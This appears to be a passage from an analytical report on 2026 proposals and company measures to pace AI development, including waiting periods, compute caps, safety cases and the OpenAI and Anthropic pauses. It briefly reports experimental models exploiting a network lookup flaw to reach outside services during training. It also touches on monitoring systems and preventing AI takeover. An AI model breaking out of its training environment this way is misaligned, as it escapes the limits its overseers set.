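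The group warned that fixed shares gain most of their time at low levels of capability, although time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. In Gan's formulas, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of a lab's computing power lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 33. About 14 of the 15 extra months fall in the first half of the capability scale, and only one in the second half, where Gan places three quarters of the danger. This happens because the lab's computing power keeps growing during the longer takeoff. At the halfway point, the lab has about five times as much as it would have had there at full speed, so capability research gets about half the computing power it would have had, despite the tenfold cut in its share.

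A fifteen-month delay is also longer than the one-year lead. But the AI Futures Project assumes that some safety research will improve capabilities too, as much as another 5 percent of computing power would, which shortens the delay to about 10 months.

By contrast, a waiting period slows research more when models improve quickly, because an old model is then a greater handicap. At full speed in Gan's scenario, a lab that had to use a three-month-old model would do research about 12 percent more slowly in month 6 and about 69 percent more slowly in month 18. If AI advances slowly, the rule has little effect on research, since a three-month-old model is almost as good as a new one. The AI Futures Project thinks this could make waiting periods acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself. A false alarm would also do less harm under such a rule, at least if the alarm was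 about fast self-improvement.

A cap on risk slows companies only when assessors judge the danger high, which should put the extra time where it is most useful. A company could also stay under the cap by using safer methods instead of slowing down. The cap in the group's example is 1 percent a month for each company. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

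Gan compares the rules by what happens if safety research is less productive than people hope. Under fixed shares, the dates at which AI reaches each level stay the same and the risk varies, while under a cap the monthly hazard stays the same and the delay varies. The figures below follow from Gan's formulas and assume a single lab with no rivals, in place of the three companies in the AI Futures Project's example. The cap is 0.049 a month for the three together, or about 1.6 percent each, which Gan considers close to the group's 1 percent. The lab under fixed shares uses 5 percent of its computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety. The lab under the cap follows the strict version of learn-then-replay, which serves no customers until it finishes.

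| | Safety research as productive as Gan assumes | Half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares: delay | 15 months | 15 months |
| Fixed shares: chance of catastrophe | about 12% | about 56% |
| Cap of 0.049 a month for three companies together: delay | 4 to 5 months | about 23 months |

With half the productivity, meeting this cap would take a delay of at least 16 months, however the computing power was divided. A government with a one-year lead would then have to loosen the cap or let its rival catch up. A cap therefore only postpones the choice between the two errors until the lead runs out.

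The rules also require inspectors to know different things. A waiting period requires them to find out which model a company uses for research, and fixed shares require them to classify what its chips are doing. A cap requires them to estimate the hazard itself, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Why the AI Futures Project turned against safety cases for now

A *safety case* is a company's argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find it unconvincing, the company has to halt until it addresses their concerns. In August, the AI Futures Project called a risk cap based on such assessments its best guess at the ideal rule, if governments carried it out well. But on November 30, Westover (2026) advised against this approach for now in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the project's blog.

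Westover's main worry is that auditors would approve dangerous models. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Any such case would rest on contested judgments, and companies would push hard to continue. The companies could then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

Safety cases may also slow companies down too late. Westover compares relying on them to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge. This would be foolish even if the driver knew exactly where the edge was, because the brakes may work less well than expected. A company that promises to stop later also does less to persuade a rival than one that slows down now, and if the stop comes without warning, governments may have no time to negotiate.

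Some dangers do not depend on a company releasing or running a model. A thief could steal the company's methods and use them to build a dangerous system, even if the company never built one itself. Westover admits that this does not settle whether to pause immediately, because it might be better to wait until AI can help secure the company's computers before pausing. Auditors who looked only at the risks of a particular model would miss this question.

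Westover also warns of the opposite error, in which auditors who are too hard to satisfy might hold a country back until an adversary builds powerful AI first.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the August post had already warned that companies would put pressure on the assessors, that assessments could overlook theft, and that this option needed the most preparation. It advised governments to begin with simpler rules. Westover still wants a science of risk assessment, and wants governments to use it when they decide how fast AI should advance, but has changed position on what to do first. By November, safety cases had become a popular way to put pacing into practice, and Westover thought there was already enough evidence that full speed was unsafe.

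As a stopgap, Westover suggests a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a limit on the computing power companies may use for such research. A colleague's proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), develops the last option. It estimates that a 15 percent cap on the share of computing power used to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by about a year.

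By the group's own account in August, this kind of rule adds time when it is least useful. The two positions can be reconciled if the time is used for something other than safety research. Safety researchers learn more from advanced systems, but diplomats don't need a more capable model to negotiate, and companies can improve their security now. Slower progress also leaves less for others to steal or copy. Larsen and Dean accept that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more lasting arrangement. If governments don't, the year will have been spent mainly in the period when extra time helps least.

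### How much delay the rules would bring

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project model's estimates for two milestones. One is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. The other is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Keeping it throughout takeoff would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic also postponed the start of a training run by six weeks, which in the model delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

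These estimates are all medians of wide ranges. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models. The group suspects that its estimate of the postponed training run's effect is slightly too low.

The measures still differ enough to show that a measure's announced length is a poor guide to how much it slows AI. A two-week wait delays the second milestone by four weeks, because it holds back research again with each new model. A six-week postponement has less than a tenth of its apparent effect, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and can use them once training begins.

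About half of the delay from a waiting period, or somewhat more, comes after AI research is fully automated. The August post called for more time in this stage.

### What the companies have done

OpenAI gave details of its slowdown on August 18. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the July breach and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk rules. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that the breach had caught OpenAI's officials unaware and that the company was overhauling its research and training systems.

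OpenAI's pause covered only *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a grading system rewards its successes. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued.

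刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that OpenAI used its two-week pause in training frontier models to build a monitoring system. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and it uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones. Some commentators asked how outsiders could tell a pause for safety from an excuse for a training run that had gone badly.

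By September 11, OpenAI had launched Astra. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and that Altman had suggested at a staff meeting a voluntary pause together with rival labs. Later that month, OpenAI again suspended some training because experimental models had exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and had reached outside services. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, in environments cut off from the internet, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026).

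Anthropic announced its own measures on November 30. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for better security. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. The 14-day waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

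Of these measures, the release pause slows AI research the least, because a company can still use an unreleased model internally once the waiting period is over. It may also widen the gap between what companies have and what the public knows about. The AI Futures Project favors long waiting periods partly because they would tend to reverse that gap, so the public would have a model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

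OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total and stopped only part of its work. The company used them mostly to repair its security and monitoring, and they worked in the sense that training resumed under better conditions. They took up little of the lead and are weak evidence about whether a company would accept a slowdown of many months.

### Small steps or a single bet

Using the lead in small steps does not by itself change how likely danger must be to justify slowing down, even though it seems to avoid gambling the whole lead on one alarm. Suppose that a step uses a tenth of the lead, prevents a tenth of the harm if danger is present, and has a tenth of the downside if it is absent. Every term in the earlier calculation shrinks by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 37 percent when *q* is 0.5.

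Small steps help for two other reasons. If the first months of a pause are worth more than later ones, as in Gan's model, a developer can justify a short slowdown at a lower probability of danger than a long one. It can also end the slowdown after any step if new evidence is reassuring, and keep the rest of its lead. According to Lifland, Anthropic's 14-day trial also lets the company practise a technique it may need on a larger scale.

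These advantages depend on somebody reviewing each step. A waiting period that stays in force uses up lead with every new model, without anyone having to decide to use it. If a waiting period of 60 to 90 days became law in the US alone, the delay of three and a half to five months would amount to roughly a third of a one-year lead. The lead might shrink by less than that, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. An agency that doubled the period for good reasons could use up much of the remaining lead. A single company that adopted the rule alone could fall behind a domestic rival far sooner.

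Larsen and Dean want companies to log and classify all the work run on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Competitors could then see whether a company that claims to be slowing down really is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* takes a first step by publishing figures on how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

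Pachocki, at OpenAI, has proposed that labs adopt "common limits" on how capable their models may become, and pass each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone. The limits would rest partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, for example, so a limit on loss alone would not have covered the large training run that OpenAI put on hold in August.

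A condition for moving on makes companies wait if safety work falls behind. It does not limit how long they wait, so a milestone that proves too hard could use up the whole lead. The waiting period, by contrast, ends on a known date, even if no one has learned enough by then.

So far, small steps seem more likely to achieve too little than to use up the lead unnoticed. The measures of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic's six-week postponement, nominally the longest, may have delayed dangerous capabilities by less than three days. The risk of using up the lead could grow quickly if waiting periods of several months became law.
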